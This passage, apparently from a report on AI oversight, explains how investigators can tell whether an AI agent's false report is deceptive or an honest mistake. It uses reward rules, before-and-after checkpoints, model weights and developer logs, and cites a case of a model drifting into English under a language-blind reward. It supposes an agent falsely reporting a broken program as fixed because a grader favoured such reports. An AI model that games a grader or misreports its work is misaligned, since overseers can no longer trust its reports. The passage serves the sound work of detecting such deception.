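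The Indian company Gnani.AI documented a harmless case of the same kind in *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (Raj, Pasunuti et al., 2026). Its researchers trained a model with rewards that did not require it to answer in the language requested. On one set of reading questions in Indian languages, the share of answers in English rose from 8.7% to 91.7%. The researchers could explain the change because they had the reward rules and the checkpoints from before and after this training. When they added a reward for using the right language in a separate version of the model, it went back to answering in that language. An overseer investigating deception would likewise want a before-and-after comparison, the reward rules, and a new training run with the suspect reward changed.

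The weights can still help an overseer tell whether a false report is deceptive or an honest mistake, which the text alone may not show. Casper and colleagues cite research in which models sometimes represented something like truth in their internal values. If those values suggest that the agent "knew" the program was still broken, the overseer has better grounds for calling the report deceptive. These methods are imperfect, so a specialist should also check a sample of attempts by hand.

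Finally, the developer's decision logs, unlike the weights, can show whether staff noticed that the grader favoured false reports and what they did about it.
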